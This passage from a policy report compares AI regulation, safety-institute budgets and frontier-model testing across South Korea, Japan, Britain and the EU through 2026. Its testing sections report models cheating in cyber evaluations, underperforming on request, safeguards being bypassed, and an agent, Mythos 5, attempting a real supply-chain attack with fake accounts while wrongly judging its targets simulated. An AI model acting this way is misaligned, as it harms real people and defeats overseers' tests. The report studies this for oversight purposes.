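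It needs a Korean representative because it had more than one million daily users. The decree uses average daily users over the last three months of the previous year, so a rival that launched in spring 2026 could not reach that threshold before 2027. The rival could need a representative sooner if its total revenue in 2025 was at least ₩1 trillion, or its revenue from AI services was at least ₩10 billion.

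The representative would submit any frontier safety results and deal with the ministry on high-impact AI. The International Trade Administration advises American companies to prepare their notices in Korean. Inside a chat, a logo or an on-screen message may be enough notice, but if a user downloads a realistic fake video of a politician, the video itself needs a label that people can recognise.

The company would have more duties in South Korea if it also sold its model for screening loan applicants. It would have to check whether the new service was high-impact and, if so, plan for the risks, explain the results and have people supervise the system. In Japan, the same sale would add no duties under the AI Promotion Act, though privacy and financial rules could still apply.

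If someone died after following a chatbot's advice, the Korean ministry could investigate at once, despite the grace period. It could order the company to correct a breach and fine it for refusing. Japanese officials could study the case under Article 16 and give advice, but any penalty would have to come from another law.

### Whether the Korean law has any bite

Min called the Korean Act "all roar, no bite" based on the draft decree of September 2025. Min objected not only to the fines and the grace period, but also to the ministry's choice not to add new uses to the high-impact list, which it had the power to do, and to a compute threshold that few models would reach. Under the draft, a company using another firm's AI didn't need to take separate measures if the developer had met its obligations. Min concluded that meaningful oversight would have to come from South Korea's privacy law,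 which a stronger agency enforces.

Much of this criticism has held up. The ministry has so far committed to a grace period of only one year, rather than the several Min expected, but it has also suspended most investigations. The maximum fine is too small to influence a large AI company. A company that expected to spend more than US$20,000 obeying an order might sensibly pay the fine instead, unless it worried about its reputation.

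Lee gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which people used in January 2026 to turn ordinary photographs into sexual images. Lee says the Act would have required only a label, with a fine of up to ₩30 million for omitting it. According to Shin & Kim, even this overstates the penalty, because a missing label leads first to an order. The Act gives victims no compensation. South Korea's separate criminal laws against sexual deepfakes target the people who make or view them, while the EU's new ban applies to companies whose systems produce such images.

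ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) makes the opposite complaint, that "blunt regulatory mandates" could hold back South Korean AI. In a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, 98% of 101 local AI startups said they weren't ready to comply. These complaints are some evidence against the idea that the law has no effect, since companies have little reason to ask for 19 changes to rules that don't affect them. Kang also told the November seminar that firms were considering a separate "medium-risk" category for services that could harm consumers without counting as high-impact. That suggests the Act has some influence even without fines. But most training data summaries in the EU appeared only as enforcement approached, which is a reason not to expect too much from voluntary compliance.

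Defenders of both countries can reply that each has more binding AI rules now than in 2024. This is true and important for South Korea, where no company had a duty under the AI Basic Act in 2024 and many do today. But parliament had passed the Act by the end of that year, so the government deserves credit for applying the duties on time, not for adding them. Its own main contributions since then have been a decree that kept the duties narrow, a pause in enforcement and more support for industry.

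The reply is much weaker for Japan, where the new obligations with practical force fall on ministries. A chatbot company that ignored every voluntary guideline in 2024 could still ignore them in 2026 without breaking the AI Promotion Act. The Act gives the government a legal basis for examining misuse, but if officials found a company's AI dangerous and the company rejected their advice, they would have to use another law or ask parliament for a new one.

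## Budgets and staff of the bodies that study AI risk

Neither Britain nor Japan has binding safety rules for frontier developers, but both put more resources into their safety institutes after 2024. Britain hired many more technical staff and later promised extra money. Japan's latest supplementary budget for J-AISI was about 23 times the earlier one, but the institute had only 31 people in April 2026. The evidence doesn't establish whether the EU's AI Office and the South Korean institute grew.

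| Body | Around the end of 2024 | Latest figure | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UK AISI, staff** | Just over 30 technical researchers (count, May 2024); 50 to 60 by year end (target) | More than 100 technical staff (count, year to March 2026); more than 200 in all (count, September 2025) | 300 in all (target, undated) |
| **UK AISI, money** | Initial £100 million, first given to the taskforce | £66 million a year (stated funding, by June 2026) | £240 million for 2026–27 to 2029–30 (settlement); £120 million more (announced October 2026) |
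| **J-AISI, staff** | – | 31, including people with other posts (count, April 2026) | 60, then 100 (roadmap); 200 (prime minister's aim) |
| **J-AISI, money** | ¥380 million (fiscal 2024 supplementary budget) | ¥8.8 billion (fiscal 2025 supplementary budget) | Regular funding under discussion |
| **EU AI Office** | – | – | – |
| **South Korean institute** | – | – | – |

A dash marks a missing figure and doesn't mean that the body has never published one.

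The British sums are either settlements, which the Treasury sets aside for future years, or stated funding, which the institute has available in one year. Neither is the amount the institute actually spent, which could be lower if posts stay empty.

### Four counts of the British staff

UK AISI appears in different places as a body of 90, 100 or 200 people:

- Japan's Cabinet Office counted 90 specialists in September 2025.
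- It also counted more than 200 staff of all kinds on the same date, and recorded a target of 300.
- DSIT (2026) reported more than 100 technical staff in its accounts for the year to March 2026.
- The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gave a figure of roughly 100 employees in May.

The first three figures are compatible. If "specialists" and "technical staff" mean the same people, the institute had 90 of them in September 2025 and more than 100 by spring 2026. Another hundred or so worked on policy, operations and strategy. The newspaper's figure is consistent with the others only if it excludes those people.

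Mixing the counts produces false trends. Comparing 30 technical researchers in 2024 with 200 staff in 2025 suggests nearly sevenfold growth, and comparing those 200 with "roughly 100 employees" suggests that half had left by May. Technical staff in fact roughly tripled between May 2024 and spring 2026. Growth since the end of 2024 was smaller because the institute was hiring quickly that year, and if it met its target of 50 to 60, the number has about doubled since then.

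The institute did this on public-sector pay, which is at most £145,000 a year for staff other than senior leaders. The New York Times reported that many had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Ian Hogarth, the chair, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and nearly $900 billion by May 2026. An institute that relies on people giving up so much money could lose staff even while its budget grows.

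### What the British settlement amounts to each year

Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government gave UK AISI £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years. The money was part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Highways Magazine says covers 2026–27 to 2029–30.

If the institute's share covers the same four years, it comes to £60 million a year. AISI states its funding as £66 million per financial year, so the settlement looks like a 9% cut before inflation, although the higher figure could include grants or equipment that the Treasury counts elsewhere. £60 million is probably close to the 2024–25 level that ministers had promised to maintain. The Spending Review is therefore decent evidence that Britain kept its promise, but not that funding grew.

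The growth came with the change of government. On 24 October 2026, just before his first Budget, Chancellor John Healey announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and work on technical standards, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury's entry for the institute gives no years, which makes a large difference to the annual figure:

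| If the £120 million covers | Extra per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| All four years of the settlement | £30 million | £90 million |
| The three years from 2027–28 | £40 million | £100 million in those years |
| A single year | £120 million | £180 million once, then £60 million |

In all three cases the four-year total rises by half, to £360 million. This counts as an increase in resources by the measure set out earlier, though most of the increase has so far only been promised.

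The New York Times had already put the government money behind the institute at £360 million in May, without giving a period. The matching figure is a coincidence, because it can't have included a sum that Healey announced five months later. The newspaper compared the £360 million with the roughly $10 million that the institute's American counterpart was due to receive in 2026. That makes the British body look 48 times better funded, but its figure probably covers several years rather than one. At the newspaper's exchange rate, £66 million a year is about $88 million, so the annual gap is closer to nine to one.

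### The Alignment Project

UK AISI also funds outside research. In July 2025 it and its Canadian counterpart announced the Alignment Project, a fund that Japan's Cabinet Office puts at about ¥3 billion, or £15 million at the exchange rate in its paper. AISI says it is mobilising more than £15 million in grants, probably largely the same money. Its earlier grants scheme had £8.5 million earmarked in 2024.

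Some of the project's £15 million may come from outside the British budget, so it isn't quite comparable with the institute's own funding. In a trade report by Greenberg, Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, described the project as a joint effort by governments, industry, philanthropists, venture capital and researchers. Adding the full £15 million to the institute's funding could therefore overstate what taxpayers provide.

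### From the technology department to the centre of government

When Burnham's government abolished DSIT in July 2026, it moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector as responsibilities that moved with it. In late November, the page on the institute's website carrying the letter from de Zoete and Burnikell still placed the institute in DSIT.

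In 2024, Labour's Peter Kyle planned to move the institute to arm's length from ministers and give it a basis in law. The arm's-length agency created in the July reorganisation was instead for services such as recruitment, pensions and government cars.

The new position has the advantage of bringing the institute closer to the prime minister. Its directors wrote to Burnham about the risk of losing control of AI, and a day later he repeated their warning to senior MPs. But one department now houses both the experts who look for dangers in AI and the officials whose job is to spread it through the civil service. If the experts found a serious fault in a model that thousands of civil servants were using, the ministers responsible for both groups would have to decide how seriously to treat it. And because no statute protects the institute, a later prime minister could move or shrink it as easily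 as Burnham moved it.

The leadership changed in the same period. In May the interim director was Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ. By November Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were in charge. Jade Leung, who had helped to build the institute as its chief technology officer, gave up that full-time post at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She stayed on as vice-chair and became security adviser to Burnham's new AI Taskforce. The institute lost a full-time technical head, which headcount figures don't reflect, but these changes don't suggest that the government was running it down.

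### Japan's plan for 200 people

Some of J-AISI's 31 staff also hold posts at the public agency that houses it or at RIKEN, a national research institute, so its full-time staff number fewer than 31. Japan's Cabinet Office gives a separate count of specialists for the British institute but not for J-AISI, so the technical staff of the two can't be compared.

| Staff | Date | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
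| About 30 | December 2025 | Count |
| 31 | April 2026 | Count |
| 60 | Fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027 | Draft roadmap |
| 100 | Fiscal 2028, which ends in March 2029 | Draft roadmap |
| 200 | None | Prime minister's aim |

The Basic Plan called for the first doubling of staff "immediately", but the number had barely changed by April 2026, and the roadmap set a deadline of March 2027. The roadmap then adds 40 people over two years. If J-AISI kept adding 20 people a year, it would reach 200 only in fiscal 2033. By then, 200 may not put it "on a par with Britain", where the target is already 300.

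Not all the new people will test AI. Of the 29 extra staff needed to reach 60, the Cabinet Office hoped to borrow 13 from ministries, usually for one or two years. It was still negotiating the number in April. It planned to use them as follows:

- Three would run the organisation, handling budgets, contracts and personnel.
- One would deal with foreign institutes.
- Five would work on guidelines, data quality and certification in fields such as healthcare, robotics and finance.
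- Three would work on AI security and national defence.
- One would survey how people use AI, including improper uses.

J-AISI was also hiring engineers directly, mainly researchers, who will matter more than ministry staff for its ability to evaluate models. Its headcount could therefore reach 60 while its technical capacity grows much less. Ministries were to send their staff by about July 2026. That date has passed, so the next published headcount should show whether they did.

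In December 2025 Japan's governing party urged the government to let J-AISI pay more than civil service salaries, make the Cabinet Office jointly responsible for it, and give it regular funding. In April the Cabinet Office was still considering the last two proposals. Joint responsibility would require a change in the law.

Even so, the plan counts against the view that growth had pushed safety aside in Japan. According to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025), some members of an expert panel wanted the draft Basic Plan to set numerical targets for AI use and investment as well. The government refused, saying it was too early. The draft therefore included an approximate staffing goal for J-AISI but no target for how many Japanese people should use AI.

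### Japan's growth rate without one-off money

The increase in J-AISI's money looks enormous:

¥8.8 billion ÷ ¥0.38 billion = 23.2

The increase from ¥380 million is more than 2,200%. But both sums come from supplementary budgets, so neither shows what J-AISI receives in an ordinary year. Excluding one-off money removes both sums, and a growth rate then can't be calculated without the institute's regular budget. Excluding only the newer sum would be worse, because J-AISI's funding would seem to have fallen from ¥380 million to nothing.

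A rough alternative is to spread the new money over the three years of the roadmap:

¥8.8 billion ÷ 3 = about ¥2.9 billion a year, or 7.7 times the earlier supplement

This assumes that the money has to last until March 2029 and that no more will arrive, neither of which the Cabinet Office has said. It still shows how much of the headline figure could depend on timing.

Some of the ¥8.8 billion will go to other bodies, including a national laboratory that Japan's Cabinet Office plans to commission to study the safety of robots that work alongside people. The rest is to pay for tests of Japanese-language output, tools for checking AI agents, computing power, and preparations for a dedicated facility where J-AISI could evaluate frontier models before release.

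The supplement is worth about £44 million, or some £730,000 for each of the 60 people J-AISI hopes to have. UK AISI's £66 million comes to about £330,000 for each of its 200. With so much money per person, J-AISI will have to spend much of it on equipment and contractors. It has relied on contractors before, when NEC and other firms built an automated testing tool that J-AISI published under its own name. Contractors can build a test facility quickly, but running it after the supplement is spent will take permanent staff and a regular budget, and in April J-AISI did not have enough of either.

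### Why the European and South Korean bodies need a different test

A headcount alone wouldn't settle the question for the other two governments, because their bodies do different jobs. Japan's Cabinet Office sorts the world's AI safety bodies into three types: those that build the ability to test models inside government (Britain and the United States), those that rely on law and market rules (the EU), and those that draw on open-source tools and the research community (Singapore, Canada and South Korea). A lawyer who drafts demands for information does the central work of the EU AI Office, but would count as support staff at UK AISI.

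The AI Office's new enforcement powers and wider supervisory role also gave it considerably more work in 2026. Even with as many staff as in 2024, it would have more work per person. The useful figures are therefore how many technical staff and lawyers it assigns to general-purpose models, and how many such posts are vacant.

South Korea's science ministry enforces the AI Basic Act, so a small AI safety institute wouldn't by itself mean weak enforcement. But President Lee's proposed AI budget for 2026 was more than three times the 2025 amount, so the institute's funding would have had to more than triple to keep its share.

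### Safety money as a share of AI spending

Britain and Japan spent heavily on AI in general during the same years, so a safety institute's budget could grow while its share of total AI spending fell. The table compares each institute's funding with the wider package it came from or accompanied.

| Package | Safety institute | All AI spending listed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Spending Review, 2025 | £240 million | £2 billion | 12% |
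| UK package, October 2026 | £120 million | £621 million | 19% |
| Both British packages | £360 million | £2.62 billion | 14% |
| Japan, fiscal 2025 supplementary budget | ¥8.8 billion | More than ¥400 billion | At most 2.2% |

The British share rose in 2026. Funding also shifted towards UK AISI relative to the unit that backs British AI companies. In the Spending Review, ministers gave that unit up to £500 million, about twice what UK AISI got. In October 2026 they gave the unit's investment fund another £60 million, half of what they added for UK AISI.

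The October package can support a much higher figure. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) counted four security programmes, which take two thirds of the £621 million. (Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, put the whole package at more than £700 million, so the itemised list is incomplete.) But most of that security money is for using AI against other threats:

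- £165 million goes to biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats.
- £130 million goes to cyber defence, including AI tools that look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
- £120 million goes to UK AISI, the only one of the four whose main purpose is to examine AI itself.

These programmes may well save lives, but ministers can't use a better system for spotting epidemics to find out whether a new model can deceive its developers, so the narrower figure of 19% is the right one for AI risk. The larger sum for biological and cyber defence somewhat supports the view that governments moved towards national security, although UK AISI's funding grew too.

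OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to provide the biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the public money going into it. The credits aren't government spending and probably cost the companies less than their stated value. They will also make a public laboratory dependent on two firms whose models UK AISI has to judge.

Japan's share is far smaller than Britain's, but the gap is hard to measure exactly because the British plan mostly funds computing, skills and public services, whereas the Japanese total covers AI-related measures across the whole economic package. There is no comparable Japanese total for fiscal 2024, so whether Japan's share rose is unknown. It could have fallen only if general AI spending grew more than 23-fold.

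### Whether the sum or the share is the fairer test

The argument for measuring safety's share of AI spending is that it shows a government's priorities. A minister who doubles the safety budget while increasing growth spending tenfold has changed priorities, even though the safety institute has more money. More AI in the public sector could also require more testing, so if Japan gives 100,000 officials an AI system, someone ought to find out how it fails.

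Safety testing's share of a government's AI spending can change even when spending on testing does not. Suppose a government spends £60 million on testing and £440 million on other AI programmes, so that testing gets 12%. If it then buys a £500 million supercomputer, the share falls to 6%, although it does as much testing as before. If it cancelled the supercomputer and halved spending on the other programmes, the share would rise to about 21%, with testing still getting £60 million.

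Spending on safety and spending on growth also overlap. AISI has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, most of which the government would describe as investment in growth. Safety's share of British spending therefore understates the resources AISI can use.

The annual sum is the fairer test of whether a government retreated from safety, provided it leaves out one-off money or spreads it over the years it has to last. Testing a model costs roughly the same whether or not the government also subsidises chip design. By this measure, Britain held its funding about level and then promised a substantial increase, while Japan made a large one-time investment that it hasn't yet made permanent. The share is better evidence for judging the speeches, and it supports the claim that growth came first in both countries, especially in Japan.

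Neither measure accounts for how fast the work is growing. An institute with twice the technical staff it had in 2024 may still be falling behind if developers release models more often and each model has far more capabilities that need checking. The New York Times noted that worldwide spending on AI safety remains tiny compared with what companies spend on building and selling AI.

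## Whether the testing of advanced models continued

To test models, an institute needs money, staff and access from the companies that make them. British testers continued their work through 2025 and most of 2026, with more published results than before, but lost access to some American models for several weeks in September 2026. Japan's institute was still preparing to test frontier models. There is too little public evidence to tell whether the South Korean and EU bodies tested much at all.

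### Two years of British results

UK AISI had evaluated 16 models by its first anniversary in November 2024. Thirteen months later, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the total at more than 30. If both counts use the same method, the institute added about 15 models in its second year, roughly the same pace as in its first. It was also hiring quickly, so the new staff probably made the tests harder and longer rather than running more of them.

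The Trends Report, published in December 2025, was the institute's first public account of how results had changed over time:

| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks suited to an apprentice | Just over 10% success (early 2024) | 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Simplified self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers | 5% (2023) | 60% |
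| Open-ended biology questions | About 40% below the score of PhD-level experts (2022) | Up to 60% above it |

The 60% in the last row is relative to the experts' score. The experts got only 38% of the biology questions right, so a model that beat them by 60% got about 61%.

The institute also tested whether AI helps people without a scientific background write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Some used frontier models and others used only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rate rose by a smaller factor. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, an odds ratio of 4.7 would put the AI group at about 54%.

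AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, although some had become much harder to break. The expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40. AISI found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves or hide their abilities, though some could underperform when told to.

The institute's findings on cyberattacks quickly went out of date. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. If models can complete one-hour tasks today, they would complete 2.8-hour tasks in a year at the first rate and 5.9-hour tasks at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

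The Trends Report is good evidence that the institute kept testing dangerous capabilities. But it pools results and doesn't compare companies, so readers can't tell from it whether a particular model went through those tests before release.

### Output before and after the renaming

AISI's blog lists 25 posts from February 2024 up to the institute's renaming in February 2025, or about two a month, and 72 from then until the end of October 2026, or about three and a half a month. This is a rough comparison, and some of the posts announce partnerships or grants, so their content matters more than the total.

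| | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests of named models** | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview; GPT-5.5; GPT-6 Astra; Kimi K3 and other open-weight models |
| **Described as tests before release** | Both | An early version of Opus 4.5 |
| **Loss of control** | Plans for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | Tests of self-replication, sabotage, escape from test environments and company monitoring systems |
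| **Effects on people** | Whether people want AI to seem human | Persuasion, information for voters, flattery, productivity at work |
| **Free software** | Inspect, Inspect Evals | Tools for secure testing, control experiments and reading agents' transcripts |

The institute runs its evaluations with Inspect, a framework that has been open to anyone since April 2024. Evaluators can give a model tools, hold a conversation over several turns and have another model grade the answers. Later additions are mainly for agents, which can take thousands of steps. One add-on isolates an agent from other computers, and others help evaluators find out how it reached a result. The software lets other institutes and companies run comparable tests, a contribution that is not reflected in the number of models tested.

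The second row of the table shows that the institute's reports became less specific about the timing of tests. In late 2024 the institute labelled its two reports on individual models "pre-deployment" evaluations, which it carried out jointly with its American counterpart. It didn't highlight when the tests took place in most of its later reports. The institute may have had access to later models just as early, but this is harder for outsiders to confirm.

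### Whether the subjects narrowed

Cyberattacks did become more prominent in the institute's posts, but only about a year after the renaming. No post from the rest of 2025 was mainly about how well models can hack. From early 2026, at least eight posts covered AI in cyberattacks or cyber defence, including the reports on Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3. The timing fits the jump in what models could do better than Peter Kyle's renaming of the institute.

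The institute also continued its work on biology and chemistry. In October 2026 it published a test of whether coding agents could rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to those tools provides less protection than it seems to.

Much of the institute's other work has little to do with hostile users. In April 2026 it examined whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In June it published a test, in five languages, of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. It also ran a pilot study on productivity with the government's Future of Work Unit. The testing as a whole therefore still went beyond cyber and biological misuse, but the reports on individual new models were almost entirely about cyber. The report on GPT-5.5, for example, contains little about how the model affects its users.

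### When a test goes wrong

More testing doesn't necessarily produce better information. Evaluators usually limit how much computing an agent can use on a task, and in July 2026 the institute showed that raising the limit changes how capable a model appears. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported the institute's warning that tests with low limits could distort decisions about whether to release a model. An institute that gets a model for only a few days, or has to ration computing, might therefore give a reassuring result that a longer or better-funded test would have overturned.

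Models can also distort results by cheating. AISI reported that same month that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities. Cheating can make a model seem better at a task than it is. It also shows that the model will break rules, which may be the more important finding.

The most serious problem came in July 2026, when the institute discovered that agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted against real people. AISI (2026) reported that in the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, an attack on software that other people rely on. The model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real harm.

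The institute then investigated why. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in a simulation and studied the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for deciding that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

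Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence despite the usual excuse that the model knew nobody could get hurt, because a model can reach that conclusion wrongly. The incident was a failure of the institute's containment, which it has since tightened. It also led to some of the institute's most useful work on loss of control. The institute published the failure, though it could have had an obvious interest in keeping quiet.

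### The Mythos 5.1 episode

The institute had never had complete access to companies' models. According to Computer Weekly, a Commons committee was concerned before the 2024 election about reports that the institute couldn't get some models before release. But Anthropic had been one of the institute's closest partners, so the events of September 2026 attracted a lot of attention.

In early September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life sciences, without submitting it to UK AISI. The *Financial Times* first reported this, and *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) described it as the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations had access, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. The Cabinet Office said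 the institute continued to collaborate closely with Anthropic, which neither confirmed nor denied the story.

Anthropic had not put Mythos 5.1 on general sale, so the missed test was in that respect less serious than the headlines implied. It was more serious in another, because the model was built for cybersecurity and biology, the subjects the institute knows best. Jones gives no sign that the July incident, which involved an earlier Mythos model, played any part in the decision.

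On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later *Politico* reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Neither company replied when Kelly asked for confirmation, but a senior US official defended the arrangement to *Politico*, saying "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

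That claim is a little hard to reconcile with the testing of GPT-6 Astra. According to Jones, UK AISI tested the model in early September, the same week OpenAI released it. Perhaps American agencies had already finished testing it. If so, the policy was about the order of testing, and Britain could still get a model in time if the American review was quick enough.

On 12 October Narayan, the AI minister, said that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models. The Cabinet Office credited work with developers and the US government. Narayan also said Britain would keep its access before release, as Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reported from an interview with Bloomberg. The evidence for each step differs:

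| Date in 2026 | What happened | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | Mythos 5.1 goes to US organisations only | Anthropic said so |
| Early September | UK AISI doesn't get to test it first | Press reports; the Cabinet Office did not deny it |
| By 24 September | The White House asks to go first with new models | *Politico*'s unnamed sources; a US official defended the policy |
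| 12 October | UK AISI is testing the latest generation | Official British statement |
| 12 October | Britain will keep its access before release | Narayan's public assurance |
| 3 December | UK AISI is still testing models before release | Ministerial answer to Parliament, with no model named |

The British statements of 12 October combined a claim about testing models that had been on sale since September with one about access to future models before release. Tests of the released models would be welcome, but they could no longer inform the decision to release them. Access before release matters more, and Narayan was cautious about it. He told Bloomberg he was "very confident" about testing the latest models, but also that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

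The most recent evidence suggests the arrangement has held. On 3 December the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told Parliament that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, 2026, *USA*). A day later Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland wrote to Liam Byrne's Commons business committee that the company looked forward to continuing its work with the institute (White, 2026, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Neither said that Britain would see every new model, and it is unclear whether American agencies still see them first.

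In the letter, White also declined to give MPs the full text of a report on Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Byrne had asked about passages missing from the report, and White said they were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding them made METR's work harder to verify.

### Would a law have secured the test?

Throughout September, UK AISI had its budget, staff and software, but no right to see the models. Two months earlier, a research group had called for a British regulator that could compel access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*. What happened in September seems to support its argument.

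Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would have given ministers bargaining power over Opus 5.5, since Anthropic would have had to choose between a British launch and the American request. It would not have affected Mythos 5.1 while Anthropic offered that model only to US organisations. A British order to hand over a model held in California would also be difficult to enforce if the US government objected.

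Even so, a legal duty would have changed the negotiation. Without one, a company that followed Washington's request broke no British law and lost no British customers, so ministers could only ask. A duty would have made Washington weigh the cost to American companies of being shut out of the British market. Whether that would have been enough depends on how much the companies value British customers and how long Britain would have been willing to go without the best models.

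The problem doesn't arise in the same way for open-weight models, which UK AISI can always test after publication because the company can no longer withdraw them. Once Moonshot, a Chinese developer, had released Kimi K3, neither Washington nor Beijing could stop Britain from testing it. UK AISI assessed the model's cyber capabilities in July 2026 together with CAISI, the US government's testing body, and found that it trailed the leading closed US models. The gap is fairly small, however. In a separate comparison, the institute found that two other open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier.

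*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described the fear in Britain in September that only the US government would review frontier AI. Other governments would then depend on American conclusions as well as American models, and there were already complaints about how little the Trump administration had disclosed of its security framework for AI. Two expert bodies can also catch each other's mistakes, which is a better argument for British access than national pride, especially when models can cheat in a test.

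### Japan, South Korea and the EU

Japan lost less in September because J-AISI could not yet properly evaluate models itself, as the Cabinet Office had judged in April. J-AISI has a cooperation agreement with Anthropic, which may help it learn, but it is unclear whether it has evaluated a frontier model since April.

The September episode also suggests a risk for J-AISI's planned test facility. According to *Politico*'s sources, US officials wanted to review new models before companies shared them with international partners in general, which include Japan. Even with 200 staff and a finished laboratory, J-AISI could depend on US approval for access to new models, because the AI Promotion Act gives it no right to demand them.

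In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office can demand access to a model but has announced no evaluation of its own. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable models do the required testing themselves. An American request to hold back a model would not cancel their duties once they sold it in Europe. The AI Office has not yet had to deal with a company using such a request as an excuse.

It is unclear whether South Korea's safety institute has tested frontier models since 2024. The institute started from almost nothing, so almost any evaluation would count as an increase. The AI Basic Act doesn't show whether it has done any, because the Act leaves the assessment of very large models to their developers.

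### The international network

The network of public testing bodies to which all four governments belong survived the turn to growth, but by February 2026 it had changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits "safety" and "institutes", and describes a technical method but not its purpose.

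In July 2025 the network published a joint exercise on testing AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The main aim was to improve testing methods, which is a sensible use of a network whose members have very different resources. Two institutes can run apparently identical tests and get different scores if one gives the agent better tools or more attempts, and a joint exercise helps them find out why. The exercise is weaker evidence of oversight, because members can agree on how to test an agent even if none of them has seen a company's next model.

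The network kept working after it was renamed. In February 2026, ahead of the India summit, it set out where its members agreed on evaluation and which questions remained open. It met again in Seoul in July to work on best practice. The publications from February and July were about how to test, so they don't show that the members were still testing models together.

The British institute did more of its practical work with single partners. The clearest example is its Kimi K3 assessment with CAISI, which shows that British and American officials could still test a model together in the summer of 2026. Two months later the White House asked American companies to make Britain wait, so technical cooperation evidently did not guarantee UK AISI timely access to models. Since 2025 the institute has also added or deepened partnerships with Australia and Germany, but neither country has a frontier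 developer on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic whose models it could offer in return.

### Whether testing changed any release

No company is publicly known to have cancelled or delayed a release because of a British test. UK AISI's founding paper left release decisions to the companies rather than the institute. In October 2026 Narayan was still appealing to developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

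On 28 September the institute announced that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. By then people had been using the model for more than three weeks. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI saw the findings privately before the release and decided that its safeguards were sufficient, or saw them only afterwards.

The institute is more likely to have influenced companies' safeguards than their release dates. It has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to find ways around their safeguards, and in 2026 it began attacking the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI. Developers can fix a weakness without delaying a release. The two models in the Trends Report differed greatly in how much effort it took to get around their safeguards, which is consistent with such fixes, but the companies have their own testers and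 would have made some of the improvements anyway.

In late November, the Conservative MP David Reed asked in Parliament about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model, and whether British ministers had discussed it with the US government. Elmore replied that the two governments talk regularly about frontier AI, but didn't connect the pause to UK AISI's tests.
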